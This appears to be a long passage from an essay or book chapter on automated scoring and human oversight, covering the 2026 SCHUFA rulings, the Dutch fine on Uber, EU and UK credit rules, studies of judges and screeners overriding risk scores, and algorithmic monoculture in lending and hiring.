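On 21 October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided four cases about this problem. In 2023 SCHUFA had sent each claimant a letter listing the data it stored about them and the scores it had passed on over the previous twelve months. According to *SCHUFA-Auskunft* (Schebitz, 2026), the letters included rating levels, probabilities of payment and a risk rating for each type of data. The claimants wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated the scores. An appeal court in Dresden ordered SCHUFA to tell them more, and SCHUFA appealed.

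SCHUFA won all four appeals, and the cases went back to Dresden. The Federal Court held that a bureau has to explain a score only if it was decisive for something with serious consequences, such as a refused contract. But the court also made it much easier to prove that a score was decisive. According to *SCHUFA-Urteil* (Nicolas, 2026), the court will presume this once a borrower shows that SCHUFA sent a company her score and that an unfavourable decision followed soon afterwards.

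In *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (2026), the lawyer Beata Hubrig calls this the "lightning and thunder rule". If SCHUFA sends a score on Friday and the bank refuses the loan on Monday, the borrower has to show only the two dates. SCHUFA can still argue that the bank refused because of her income, but it will have to find that out. It is better placed than she is to ask, because the bank is its customer.

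The written judgments are worse for SCHUFA than the outcome suggests. Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, reports that they name six appeal courts that had demanded too much proof from consumers. They also reject SCHUFA's general claim that explaining its weights would reveal a protected algorithm. Where a score was decisive, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed those ratings against one another, which the 2023 letters did not do.

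The court left Dresden to decide the level of detail, and told the claimants to reword two requests that it found too vague. It also doubted whether the right covers the "base score", which SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves. No lender receives this score, so it can't have caused a refusal. But it is the score people are most likely to have seen, and they may have the weakest claim to an explanation of it.

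Hubrig welcomes the easier proof but objects to the rest. She argues that people can examine the system only after they have been refused a loan or a flat because of it, when in a democracy they should be able to examine it beforehand. Vredenburgh's argument about planning supports her. Someone who plans to apply for a mortgage needs to know how the bureau will treat another credit card before she decides whether to open one. The court's reading is defensible as law, since Article 15 ties the explanation to the decisions that Article 22 covers. It helps borrowers challenge refusals, but people planning ahead must still rely on whatever bureaus choose to publish.

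### The fine on Uber

Borrowers' lawsuits have moved slowly. OQ complained in 2018, and the CJEU ruled on her case five years later. Regulators can also enforce Article 22 because it is a ban, and one did so in 2026 against a company that doesn't lend money.

The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for letting software suspend drivers (EDPB, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*). Uber's system automatically blocked a driver's account temporarily when it flagged possible fraud or when the driver's customer ratings were too low. If the ratings stayed low, it blocked the account permanently. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while blocked. The authority also found that Uber had not told them enough about how the system worked.

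The case began with complaints from 171 drivers in France. A human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, submitted the complaints to the French regulator, and the Dutch authority handled the case because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. The incidents took place between 2018 and 2022. Uber has since stopped the practices. It has also appealed, so the courts may still reduce or cancel the fine.

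On the facts in the summary, Uber is a simpler case than SCHUFA. Uber both rated the drivers and blocked them, so it could not say that someone else had made the decision. The case also suggests why collective enforcement matters. A driver who has lost a week's income can rarely afford to sue a multinational company, but a group that collects 171 similar stories can show a regulator that the problems have a common cause. An administrative fine goes to the state, however, so drivers who want their lost earnings back have to claim them separately.

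### The rules since November 2026

The word "solely" has always been a weak point in Article 22, which covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. A lender that adds a person with some real influence can fall outside it, even if the score largely determines the decision. The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules apply from 20 November 2026, avoids this problem by giving a borrower rights whenever the assessment of her credit "involves" automated processing, even if a person also took part.

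She can ask the lender for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated part. She can also give her own view and ask for a review of both the assessment and the decision. If the lender rejects her application, it must tell her that it used automated processing and that she can ask for a human assessment. The directive covers most consumer loans up to €100,000, while mortgages have their own rules.

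A directive takes effect through national laws, which states had to adopt by 20 November 2025. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026) shows that the German parliament was still considering its bill five months later. The governing parties used the bill to add a section on scoring, § 37a, to Germany's data protection act. The section came into force on 20 November 2026 and is meant to give bureaus the legal basis that the older law may have lacked.

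The digital industry association Bitkom (2026) complained that the February draft of § 37a would not provide the promised legal certainty, and objected in particular to a complete ban on address data. The older law let companies use addresses as long as they told people and did not base a score on addresses alone. An address may help to predict default, but using it penalises people for their neighbours' behaviour, and it can be a proxy for ethnic origin. Eidelson's argument about treating people as individuals supports a ban even if the ban makes scores slightly less accurate.

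The table compares the main laws that a borrower in Europe could rely on.

| Law | When it applies | What it adds | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Software alone decides, or a lender draws strongly on a bureau's score | An explanation, human intervention and a chance to contest | May 2018 |
| Consumer Credit Directive | The credit assessment involves automated processing | An explanation and a review by the lender | 20 November 2026 |
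| EU AI Act | An AI system assesses a person's credit | Duties on developers and lenders to test, document and supervise the system | 2 December 2027 |
| UK data protection law | No person is meaningfully involved | Notice, human intervention and a chance to contest | February 2026 |

The AI Act classifies credit scoring as high-risk, except for systems that detect financial fraud. Developers will have to control the quality of their data and keep records of how the system performs, and lenders will have to assign people to oversee it. These duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. Unlike a right to an explanation, they apply without a borrower's request, so they could catch small errors that affect many borrowers but that nobody appeals. Lawyers may argue over whether a simple scorecard counts as AI under the Act.

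Britain, by contrast, kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but loosened the rules in February 2026, allowing most purely automated decisions without one of the three exceptions. A British lender can now usually rely on its legitimate interests, as long as it tells people about the decision and lets them respond, reach a human and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data. For the woman with a score of 566, the practical difference may be small, because a lender in the EU could usually invoke the contract exception anyway.

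It is currently unclear whether automation is "necessary" for a contract when the lender could have hired underwriters. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting lenders rely on the contract exception even if human decision-making were feasible, PPC Land reports. The proposal would keep the right to human intervention. Few borrowers would gain from a rule that made lenders employ people merely to confirm the software's decisions, so the change seems reasonable for ordinary loans, provided that reviewers do more than repeat the software's answer.

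### A clearer score

European judges and legislators have focused mostly on explanations, but there is little evidence that explanations change outcomes. Detailed reasons made no visible difference in the challenges Stewart collected. Most of those challenges had reached a court or a regulator, though, so we can't tell from them how many borrowers read an explanation, spotted a mistake and got it corrected without a formal dispute.

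SCHUFA's new score is a more direct attempt to make credit scoring understandable. The bureau began introducing it in spring 2026, with 12 criteria in place of the old system's 250 or more. According to PwC Legal, the score is meant to be explainable, transparent, fair and open to influence by the consumer. The criteria include the number of recent credit enquiries, which borrowers can reduce by making fewer applications, and the age of their oldest credit card, which they can increase only by keeping the card for longer.

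A score with 12 criteria need not be much less accurate, since typical American scorecards use about that many. If SCHUFA's new score ranks borrowers nearly as well as the old ones, the company will find it hard to justify having used more than 250 criteria, some of them difficult to explain. SCHUFA has the data to test this by comparing the new and old scores on the same borrowers.

In June 2026 the federation of German consumer organisations reported on complaints about whether people could understand the new system (vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026)). Members of the German parliament argued in a question to the government that the new model leaves structural problems unsolved and that people still depend on assessments they can hardly follow (Bundestag (2026)). Complaints can show what confuses people, but not how common the confusion is. The members' broader point is harder to dismiss,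 because a borrower may understand all 12 criteria and still not know where the bank has set its cutoff.

That gap exists because the law divides the work of explaining a decision between SCHUFA and the bank. SCHUFA knows the weights, but the bank decides whether to approve the loan and may not know them. Under the GDPR rulings, a borrower can get part of the explanation from SCHUFA, and under the directive she can ask the bank for the rest. To learn that eight more points would have been enough, and how to earn them, she may have to make both requests and combine the answers herself.

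Few people are likely to do that. PPC Land reports that SCHUFA handles more than 165 million credit checks a year, including 2.7 million by people looking up their own data. Even if nobody looked twice, only about 4% of the people on file would have checked in a year. That share may rise now that SCHUFA offers its new score through a free account, but a right that depends on a request won't help people who never make one.

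A rule about the data itself can help everyone the data concerns, including people who have never heard of Article 22 of the GDPR. On the same day as its scoring judgment, the CJEU ruled on how long credit bureaus may keep a record that a court has released someone from their remaining debts after insolvency. Germany's public register deletes this entry after six months, but SCHUFA had kept it for three years. According to the court's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), the longer storage broke the GDPR. People still need explanations for errors peculiar to their own files, because no general rule can remove those errors.

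German companies are moving to the new score in stages, so researchers could test whether a clearer score helps people challenge a refusal. They could follow refused applicants at companies using the old and new scores, and count how many found a mistake, how many asked for a review, and how many then got the contract. They would have to allow for differences between the companies that switched early and late. If applicants with the clearer score found more mistakes but were no more successful at review, the remaining obstacle would be the review itself.

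## What human reviewers do with a score

The case for automation under enforceable rights depends partly on whether human reviewers catch a formula's errors without adding too many of their own.

Lawmakers have mostly assumed that human reviewers can oversee software effectively. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews 41 laws, court rulings and official documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasise that officials remain free to disagree with the software, and ten of those concern American risk scores for courts and child welfare. The other seven call for "meaningful" human input, but none defines it precisely.

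Green argues that most research finds people bad at judging when a formula is wrong, so promising human oversight makes doubtful systems easier to adopt but no safer. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS risk scores at sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score is useful at sentencing only if it changes some sentences, and in that case the court needed to ask whether it was good enough to do so.

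Human oversight can also shift blame. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks this would be a problem even if reviewers did their job well, because the people who chose the system would still escape responsibility.

### Bail in Kentucky

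In June 2011, a new Kentucky law added a recommendation to the risk prediction that judges could already see for each defendant. It advised against setting money bail, which a defendant must pay to leave jail, for anyone at low or moderate risk. Judges could ignore the advice, and many did. The release rate for these defendants rose by four percentage points, from 63% to 67%, when it would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the advice, according to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*. Release without money bail increased more, by 13 points across all defendants, but more than half of that gain had disappeared by early 2016, as the law professor Megan Stevenson told The Intercept (2020).

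The judges' choices also created a racial gap. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared low- and moderate-risk defendants with high-risk ones, who got no such recommendation. The recommendation made judges 17.5 percentage points more likely to spare white defendants money bail, but only 9.4 points more likely to spare Black defendants. Before the law took effect, judges had treated Black and white defendants at low or moderate risk similarly.

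Most of this difference came from variation between judges. Those who saw more Black defendants followed the advice less often, regardless of the defendant's race. Accounting for this variation reduced the racial gap in the effect by 75%, and the rest was not statistically significant. Across all risk levels, if judges had always followed the advice, Black defendants would have been 3.3 points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail, because their scores were higher on average. The actual gap was 9.3 points. A uniform recommendation can therefore produce unequal results if some courts follow it and others don't.

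RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* also supports following the recommendations. Judges who usually did so released more than three times as many defendants as those who rarely did, with no difference in recidivism. Racial disparities in detention were smaller where judges complied more.

### Sentencing in Virginia

In the early 2000s, Virginia began giving judges a risk score for people convicted of nonviolent felonies, hoping to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Anyone scoring below a cutoff received a recommendation for an alternative punishment. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared defendants just below the cutoff with nearly identical ones just above it. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23%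 shorter.

The score clearly influenced judges, but they followed fewer than half of the recommendations for alternatives to incarceration. Incarceration did not fall overall, because longer sentences for high scorers offset leniency towards low scorers. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell either.

Age was part of the reason. Young people reoffend more often, so the formula gave them higher scores, but judges have traditionally been more lenient with young people because they consider them less to blame. Introducing the score raised young defendants' chance of being locked up by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. If judges had followed the score strictly, the increase would have been 15 percentage points.

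Much of this leniency would count as error if only new crimes mattered, but a sentence is also supposed to reflect how much punishment a person deserves, which the score doesn't measure. In the version they published in 2024, Stevenson and Doleac estimate that strict compliance would have reduced incarceration overall but increased sentences for young people. Better prediction can't determine whether that trade-off is worth making.

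### Ninety per cent of bail judges

Accuracy is easier to measure in bail cases because the law often gives judges a narrower aim. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city, where judges may consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again. The formula recommended release for about 84% of defendants. Judges overrode 12% of those recommendations and more than half of the recommendations to detain.

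Like Kleinberg's team in the bail simulation, the economists used the near-random assignment of cases to judges to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released. They then compared the misconduct rate among the defendants each judge released with the estimated rate if the formula had released the same share.

On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the formula and 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. These shares depend on estimates of how many jailed defendants would have offended if released. If the economists had assumed only that all or none of them would have offended, the share of judges doing worse could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%. Several more plausible methods gave results similar to the main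 estimates.

The better judges had about as much experience as the others and overrode the formula about as often, in similar cases. They appear to have made better use of facts the formula lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to a defendant's mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were more likely to have worked in law enforcement. They also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release.

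Grove and Meehl warned that experts usually see exceptions to a formula where there are none. Most of these judges fit that warning, but the best ones show that discretion can be valuable. A court that wanted to restrict overrides to judges who use them well would need to look at their results, because seniority is a poor guide to skill.

### Calls about children in Allegheny County

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool estimates the chance that a child will be removed from home within two years, and the county's call screeners see its score when they decide which reports to investigate. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied how screeners responded when a software glitch distorted some of these scores. They found that screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval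 to override it.

The screeners had an advantage that bail judges usually lack. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* explains that the glitch had miscalculated details of families' previous contact with child welfare services, but screeners could still look up the correct history in the county's data systems. They therefore only had to notice that the formula had the facts wrong, rather than predict better than a working one.

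*Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) compares the screeners' decisions with a simulated policy of investigating every child with a high score. The table covers reports that the screeners were free to reject.

| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
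| Screeners with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| The tool alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The screeners kept the gap much smaller than a simulated policy of automatic decisions would have. But the gap was already small before they had the tool, so they may mostly have gone on deciding the same way. The simulated policy would also have led to investigations of more children in both groups.

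A narrower gap doesn't show that the screeners were more accurate. In the original analysis, the tool alone was 4.5 points more accurate than screeners using it. After the county supplied corrected data, the tool was 2 points less accurate, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer think their figures can show which was better. Accuracy at predicting removals is also a doubtful measure, because investigations can lead to removals and screeners have aims other than predicting them.

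*Better Together* (2025), a field experiment elsewhere in child protection, found that giving workers access to a scoring tool reduced racial disparities in investigations of children with low scores. A low score may have prompted workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype. Reviewers can narrow a tool's racial gap, as in Allegheny, or widen it, as in Kentucky, so adding a person doesn't necessarily make a system fairer.

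### Why people follow or reject a score

Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for excessive trust in a machine. It can lead people to act on wrong advice or to miss a problem because no alert appeared. Green reports that police in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Warnings and training reduce the bias but don't eliminate it. Explanations don't reliably help, because they can make people trust a recommendation more even when it is wrong. This is a problem for laws that rely on explanations to make human review work.

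*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores and paid attention to extreme ones. This may be sensible, since a mid-range score gives little information. But caseworkers could then miss an error that makes a high-risk case look average.

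Heavy workloads make independent checks less likely. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, bail hearings generally lasted less than five minutes, and judges usually decided beforehand from a written report, without speaking to the defendant. In Canada, immigration officers use a spreadsheet tool called Chinook that condenses visa applications. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports lawyers' complaints that officers sometimes relied on the summaries instead of reading full applications. The government replies that Chinook makes no decisions, but an officer who reads only a summary can't notice what it leaves out.

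Fear of blame affects judges too. Virginia judges told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who commits another crime has worse consequences for a judge than locking up someone who would not have reoffended. In a 2025 revision of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright estimates that Kentucky judges had used the risk levels in about 80% of cases even before the law, so the new recommendation added little to what they knew about risk. It still increased lenient decisions by 30–40% for defendants near the threshold, probably because judges could now share the blame if something went wrong.

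The same fear can make judges stricter. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct hardly changed, so the judges had evidently not become better at recognising when the formula was right.

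With language models, managers also may not know when staff are using them. *Fault Lines* (Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 17 people involved in British public-sector AI, some of whom said that council staff secretly used ChatGPT and pasted sensitive case notes into it. The interviews can't establish how common this is or whether it makes decisions worse. But a council can't check whether its staff catch a chatbot's mistakes if it doesn't know they are using one, and a family may believe that a person wrote an assessment that software drafted.

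### When a reviewer adds accuracy

Suppose the woman with a score of 566 tells an underwriter that she paid late because she was in hospital. How much this should matter depends on how common the explanation is among people who repay and people who default. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20% of repayers and 10% of defaulters with her score could document a hospital stay. The explanation is twice as common among repayers, so it doubles her odds of repayment, from about 15 to 1 to about 30 to 1. That is above the lender's break-even point of 20 to 1, so the underwriter should approve her.

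Doubling the odds of repayment adds 20 points, so the same explanation would just bring an applicant with a score of 554 to the cutoff of 574. Someone with 534 would need a fact four times as common among repayers as among defaulters, and someone with 514 would need one eight times as common. A lender with few underwriters should therefore send them cases close to the cutoff, where an ordinary piece of new evidence can justify a different decision. Rereading the credit file is unlikely to help, because the formula has already used it.

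The underwriter also needs time to phone the woman and check her documents. The underwriter must also find out what happens to the loans she approves, or she will never learn whether hospital stays deserve so much weight. Participants in the COMPAS experiments did better when they heard the result after each case. A judge rarely gets such balanced feedback. She may hear that someone she released committed a crime, but she never finds out which of the people she jailed would have caused no trouble.

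Finally, the lender must not punish her for disagreeing with the score. If it questions her about every approved loan that defaults but never about a refused applicant who would have repaid, refusing is the safest choice for her. It should judge her on all her overrides together, because even good ones sometimes end in default. A target for how often she disagrees would be no better, because she could meet it with arbitrary overrides.

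### Before the decision or on appeal

Even a fairly careful reviewer can introduce more mistakes than she corrects if most of the decisions she checks are correct. Suppose an underwriter checks 1,000 refusals, of which 40 are wrong because of errors in the file. She corrects 30 of the 40, but she also mistakenly reverses 5% of the 960 correct refusals, which is 48.

Now suppose she reviews only appeals, and 100 people appeal, including 24 of the 40 with errors in their files. With the same skill, she corrects 18 refusals and wrongly reverses about four. Appeals work better here because people with errors in their files are more likely to appeal, and they may also bring a bank statement or letter that makes the error easier to spot. But the 16 people with errors who don't appeal get no help.

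Green objects to relying on review after the fact for this reason, and because the harm has already happened by the time anyone looks. He also expects reviewers to make poor corrections, but this objection is weaker when an appellant brings new evidence, since much of the research he cites concerns people second-guessing a prediction. Delay does more harm in some decisions than in others. A lender can still approve a loan a week late, though the borrower may have lost the car or flat she wanted, but a court can't undo a week in jail. Courts therefore need to review a case carefully before they detain someone, while lenders can reasonably rely more on appeals, along with routine checks for errors that borrowers can't see.

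Green would require agencies to show that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and then to submit that evidence for public approval. One promising method is to have reviewers record a preliminary judgement before they see the score. This has improved decisions in some experiments.

The woman's lender could test that method on applicants up to 20 points below its cutoff. It could randomly assign underwriters to see the score either immediately or only after recording their own view. During the trial, it could approve all of these applicants to see who repaid. It could also add made-up files containing a known error, such as a stranger's late payment, to measure how many mistakes each underwriter caught and how many correct entries they doubted. It should keep each underwriter's results separate, because an average could obscure the few who predicted repayment better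 than the score did.

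## What happens when everyone relies on the same score

An underwriter who notices the stranger's late payment in the woman's file gets her a loan from one lender, but every other lender that buys the file will still see that late payment. The case for letting a formula decide rests mostly on studies that compare formulas with people one decision at a time. Such studies can't detect harm that appears only when a whole market uses the same formula. A shared score may also leave a refused borrower with no other lender to try.

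### Mortgages on either side of 620

In the mid-1990s, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac advised lenders to be wary of borrowers with FICO scores below 620, and the number became a rule of thumb throughout the mortgage business. After 2000, investment banks and hedge funds took over most of the trade in subprime mortgages (loans to riskier borrowers), which they bundled into securities and sold to investors. *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2007) examined more than a million of these loans from 2001 to 2006.

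About as many Americans score 621 as 619. But among loans made with little or no proof of income, the sample contained roughly twice as many to borrowers just above 620 as to borrowers just below it. The borrowers just above 620 should have been very slightly safer, but their default rate within two years was 0.5 to 1 percentage points higher, when the average was 5%. Interest rates and down payments were similar for both groups.

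Keys and colleagues think lenders checked borrowers less carefully when they expected to sell the loans. Investors bought loans based on figures such as the credit score and couldn't see whether a loan officer had checked that the borrower's job was secure, so lenders had little reason to check. Loans to borrowers with scores below 620 were harder to sell, so lenders took more care with them. For borrowers who fully documented their income and assets, the jump in lending came at 600, with no significant difference in defaults. That fits the explanation, because lenders already had much of the information they needed from the documents.

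Bubb and Kaufman, in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, used data that also included loans the lenders had kept. They found that the number of loans and the default rate both jumped at 620, but the share of loans sold did not. They concluded that lenders were following Fannie's and Freddie's guidelines on whom to examine more closely. The jump persisted in 2008 and 2009, after the private buyers had gone, which supports the critics' case. But Keys, Seru and Vig (2012), in *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, used data on both sold and bank-held loans and again found that easier sales affected how lenders screened subprime borrowers with little documentation.

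This dispute matters a great deal for regulating loan sales but less for scoring, because on either account lenders checked borrowers with scores above 620 less carefully.

The line also made it harder for some good borrowers to get loans. Suppose lenders made 100 loans just below 620, of which five defaulted, and 200 just above it, of which 12 defaulted. These are round numbers in the study's range. If similar numbers of similar people applied on both sides, the extra 100 loans above the line included seven defaults and 93 borrowers who did not default within two years. People much like those 93 had more trouble getting a loan because they scored a few points lower.

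Fannie Mae removed the minimum credit score of 620 from its automated underwriting for loan files created from 16 November 2025, according to its *Selling Guide Announcement (SEL-2025-09)* (2025). Freddie Mac had made a similar change earlier that year, according to WTOP's *Fannie Mae Drops Minimum FICO Score Requirement* (2025). Fannie Mae's software now relies on its own analysis of many risk factors, which should reduce the incentive to treat scores of 619 and 621 differently. But lenders use that software for most of their loans, so a borrower it turns down may well be assessed by it again at the next lender.

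### Why default models failed before 2008

When lenders stop collecting information, forecasts of default can fail even if the formula stays the same. *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) examines interest rates on subprime loans that lenders had sold to investors. In 1997, the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value explained 3% of the variation in rates. By 2006 they explained almost 50%, which suggests that lenders were using much less of the information they could have gathered by talking to borrowers. Credit scores could also have become more informative, but then forecasts of default should have improved.

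The predictions got worse. The team fitted a model to loans from 1997 to 2000 and applied it to later ones. The model predicted that about 6% of loans made in 2004 would default, but 13.9% did. The errors were largest for borrowers with low scores, small down payments and little paperwork, whom a loan officer could have learned most about by asking questions.

This was the selective labels problem across a whole market. A borrower who got a loan with a score of 620 in 1998 had often satisfied a loan officer as well. Once officers stopped checking, borrowers with that score were riskier as a group. A test on old loans would not have revealed the danger. When the team fitted a model for low-documentation loans to the earliest years and tried it on loans from 1999 and 2000, the average error was close to zero.

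Falling house prices also contributed to the error, but about half of it remained after the team allowed for them and refitted the model with newer loans. Rating agencies relied on similar models, and Standard & Poor's raised its predicted defaults for loans without documentation by about 60% in November 2007, months after the securities had started to lose value. Investors and rating agencies across the market had underestimated the losses together, unlike a single lender that misjudges its own customers and loses its own money.

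### Ten lenders and one score

Suppose ten lenders each refuse 10% of applicants who would repay and approve 20% of those who would default, and everyone applies to all ten. The table compares lenders whose mistakes are independent with lenders that use the same score and cutoff.

| | Independent mistakes | One shared score |
|---|---|---|
| Good applicants refused by a given lender | 10% | 10% |
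| Good applicants refused by all ten | 1 in 10 billion | 10% |
| Bad applicants approved by at least one | 89% | 20% |

An auditor who examined one lender at a time would find the same error rates in both markets. The auditor would have to follow applicants from lender to lender to notice that, under the shared score, every lender rejects the same one in ten good applicants.

Real lenders fall somewhere in between. They may use different formulas and cutoffs, but they buy their files from the same three bureaus. In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Bommasani, Creel and colleagues used three standard data sets to test the effect of sharing training data. Separate models trained on the same data were reliably more likely to fail the same people. Models adapted from one large pre-trained model gave mixed results. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*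 (2023) found that systems already in use often fail the same people, and that improving them barely changes this.

Suppose a model gives low scores to customers of one small credit union because a few of them happened to default in the data used to train it. If only one lender uses the model, it mostly harms its own business, because those customers can borrow elsewhere. But if every lender uses it, those customers can't borrow at all. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman object to exclusion on this scale even when the people excluded don't belong to any particular social group. A coincidence in old data isn't a good reason to shut someone out of credit altogether.

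Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that a shared algorithm need not exclude more people. If ten firms have one job each and 12 people apply, two will end up without a job however the firms choose. With a shared ranking, the first firm hires the top candidate, the second hires the runner-up, and so on. The reply works for jobs, but Hedden and Raghavan accept that a fixed cutoff is different, because more people are then accepted by at least one firm if the firms make independent mistakes. Lending is closer to that case, because the number of loans isn't fixed.

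Independent mistakes also help bad applicants, as the last row of the table shows. A bad applicant needs only one lender to misjudge him, and nine in ten would find one. Lenders would lose money on those loans and would probably raise their cutoffs or prices in response. Correcting an error in a shared file, by contrast, helps the good borrower without making it easier for bad ones to get loans.

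### A more accurate score and worse choices

A shared algorithm can also lower the overall quality of decisions, even if it is more accurate than the people it replaces. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved this for two firms that each hire one person.

Suppose three people apply and one of them is outstanding. Each firm's managers rank her first 60% of the time, second 20% and third 20%. The algorithm ranks her first 70% of the time, second 15% and third 15%. If both firms use the algorithm, one of them hires her unless it ranks her third, so she gets a job 85% of the time. If both rely on their own managers, the firm that chooses first picks her 60% of the time. When it misses her, the other firm's managers prefer her to the remaining candidate 70% of the time. Her chance of a job is then

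60% + 40% × 70% = 88%

She gets a fresh chance if the second firm's managers judge her, but a shared algorithm would repeat its mistake. Each firm is still better off using the algorithm, whatever its rival does, so neither has a reason to go back to having its managers decide.

The loss in this example is small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates how large the loss can be in a related hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare. Hedden and Raghavan suggest that firms could average the scores of several algorithms, which would preserve the benefit of separate opinions, but they are unsure whether this is practical.

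### Four million job applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) draws on records of about 4 million applications to 156 employers that all used one vendor, pymetrics. Applicants play online games, and a model for each position either recommends them or doesn't. The vendor reuses a person's results for 330 days, so one poor performance can count against an applicant at several companies.

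On average, the models rejected 41.8% of applications. If rejections were independent and equally likely for every application, about 3% of people who applied for four positions would be rejected for all of them, as would about one in 6,000 people who applied for ten. The actual figures were 10% and 4%. This comparison is rough because some positions are more selective than others, but the actual rates also exceeded the team's baseline, which accounts for those differences.

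Few of these people were probably unsuitable for every job, at least by the vendor's standards. At the team's request, the vendor ran 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 models, and each applicant got at least 52 recommendations. In a simulation where people applied to a plausible range of jobs, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected for every job below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

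The team also analysed an earlier experiment in which researchers sent about 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large American companies. Rejection by every company was about as common as chance predicted, which the team takes as a sign that the shared vendor caused the excess in its own data. But the experimenters had designed their applicants to be equally appealing, which weakens the comparison. Real applicants differ, and ten unconnected employers may all reject someone who is plainly unqualified. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) also shows that estimates of how much more models agree than expected can fall almost to zero, depending on the analyst's choices. Because game results were reused, some link between rejections is very likely, but its size is uncertain.

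### Credit records outside lending

Poon records that when scorecards were custom-made, "the model for x could not be used for y", even if both were lenders. Insurers and employers now use credit records for decisions unrelated to loans.

Car insurers at least build their own formulas for scoring credit records, and the Federal Trade Commission's 2007 report found that these scores predict claims. But a driver who fell behind on her credit card payments while in hospital may then pay more for insurance too, however carefully she drives, and the accuracy of the prediction doesn't settle whether she should.

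Employers often see a credit report without a score, and several American states have restricted employers' use of these reports. The economists Alexander Bartik and Scott Nelson found that the restrictions made Black job seekers, who were among the people they were meant to help, less likely to find work.

An invented example shows how this can happen. An employer hires only applicants who seem to have at least an 80% chance of staying a year. It learns little from interviewing one group of 100 applicants, but their credit reports separate 60 people with an 85% chance from 40 with a 60% chance, so it hires the 60. Without the reports, all 100 seem to have a 75% chance, so it hires none. Thin credit files harm safe borrowers in the same way. A legislature that wants to ban a source of information therefore needs to know what employers will rely on instead.

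### China's social credit system

Scholars of Chinese policy describe China's social credit system as a collection of separate programmes, many aimed at companies, that grew out of a government plan published in 2014. There is no single national score that determines what each citizen may do, though many people outside China believe there is. The central bank keeps a register of people's borrowing. Courts publish a blacklist of people who fail to obey judgments, such as orders to repay a debt, and those on it can't buy plane or high-speed train tickets. Some cities have tried their own points schemes. Sesame Credit, which foreign reports often mistook for a national score, is a private company's product.

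The court blacklist punishes people for disobeying a judgment rather than predicting their behaviour, but it is designed to make one record count in unrelated parts of life. Someone blacklisted by mistake loses far more than a borrower wrongly refused by one lender, so she needs a much faster way to get the record corrected.

### Defaults that a score helps to cause

A low score can also make default more likely, because it raises the price of the loan. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this effect makes a borrower's actual risk

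actual risk = 3% + ½ × predicted risk

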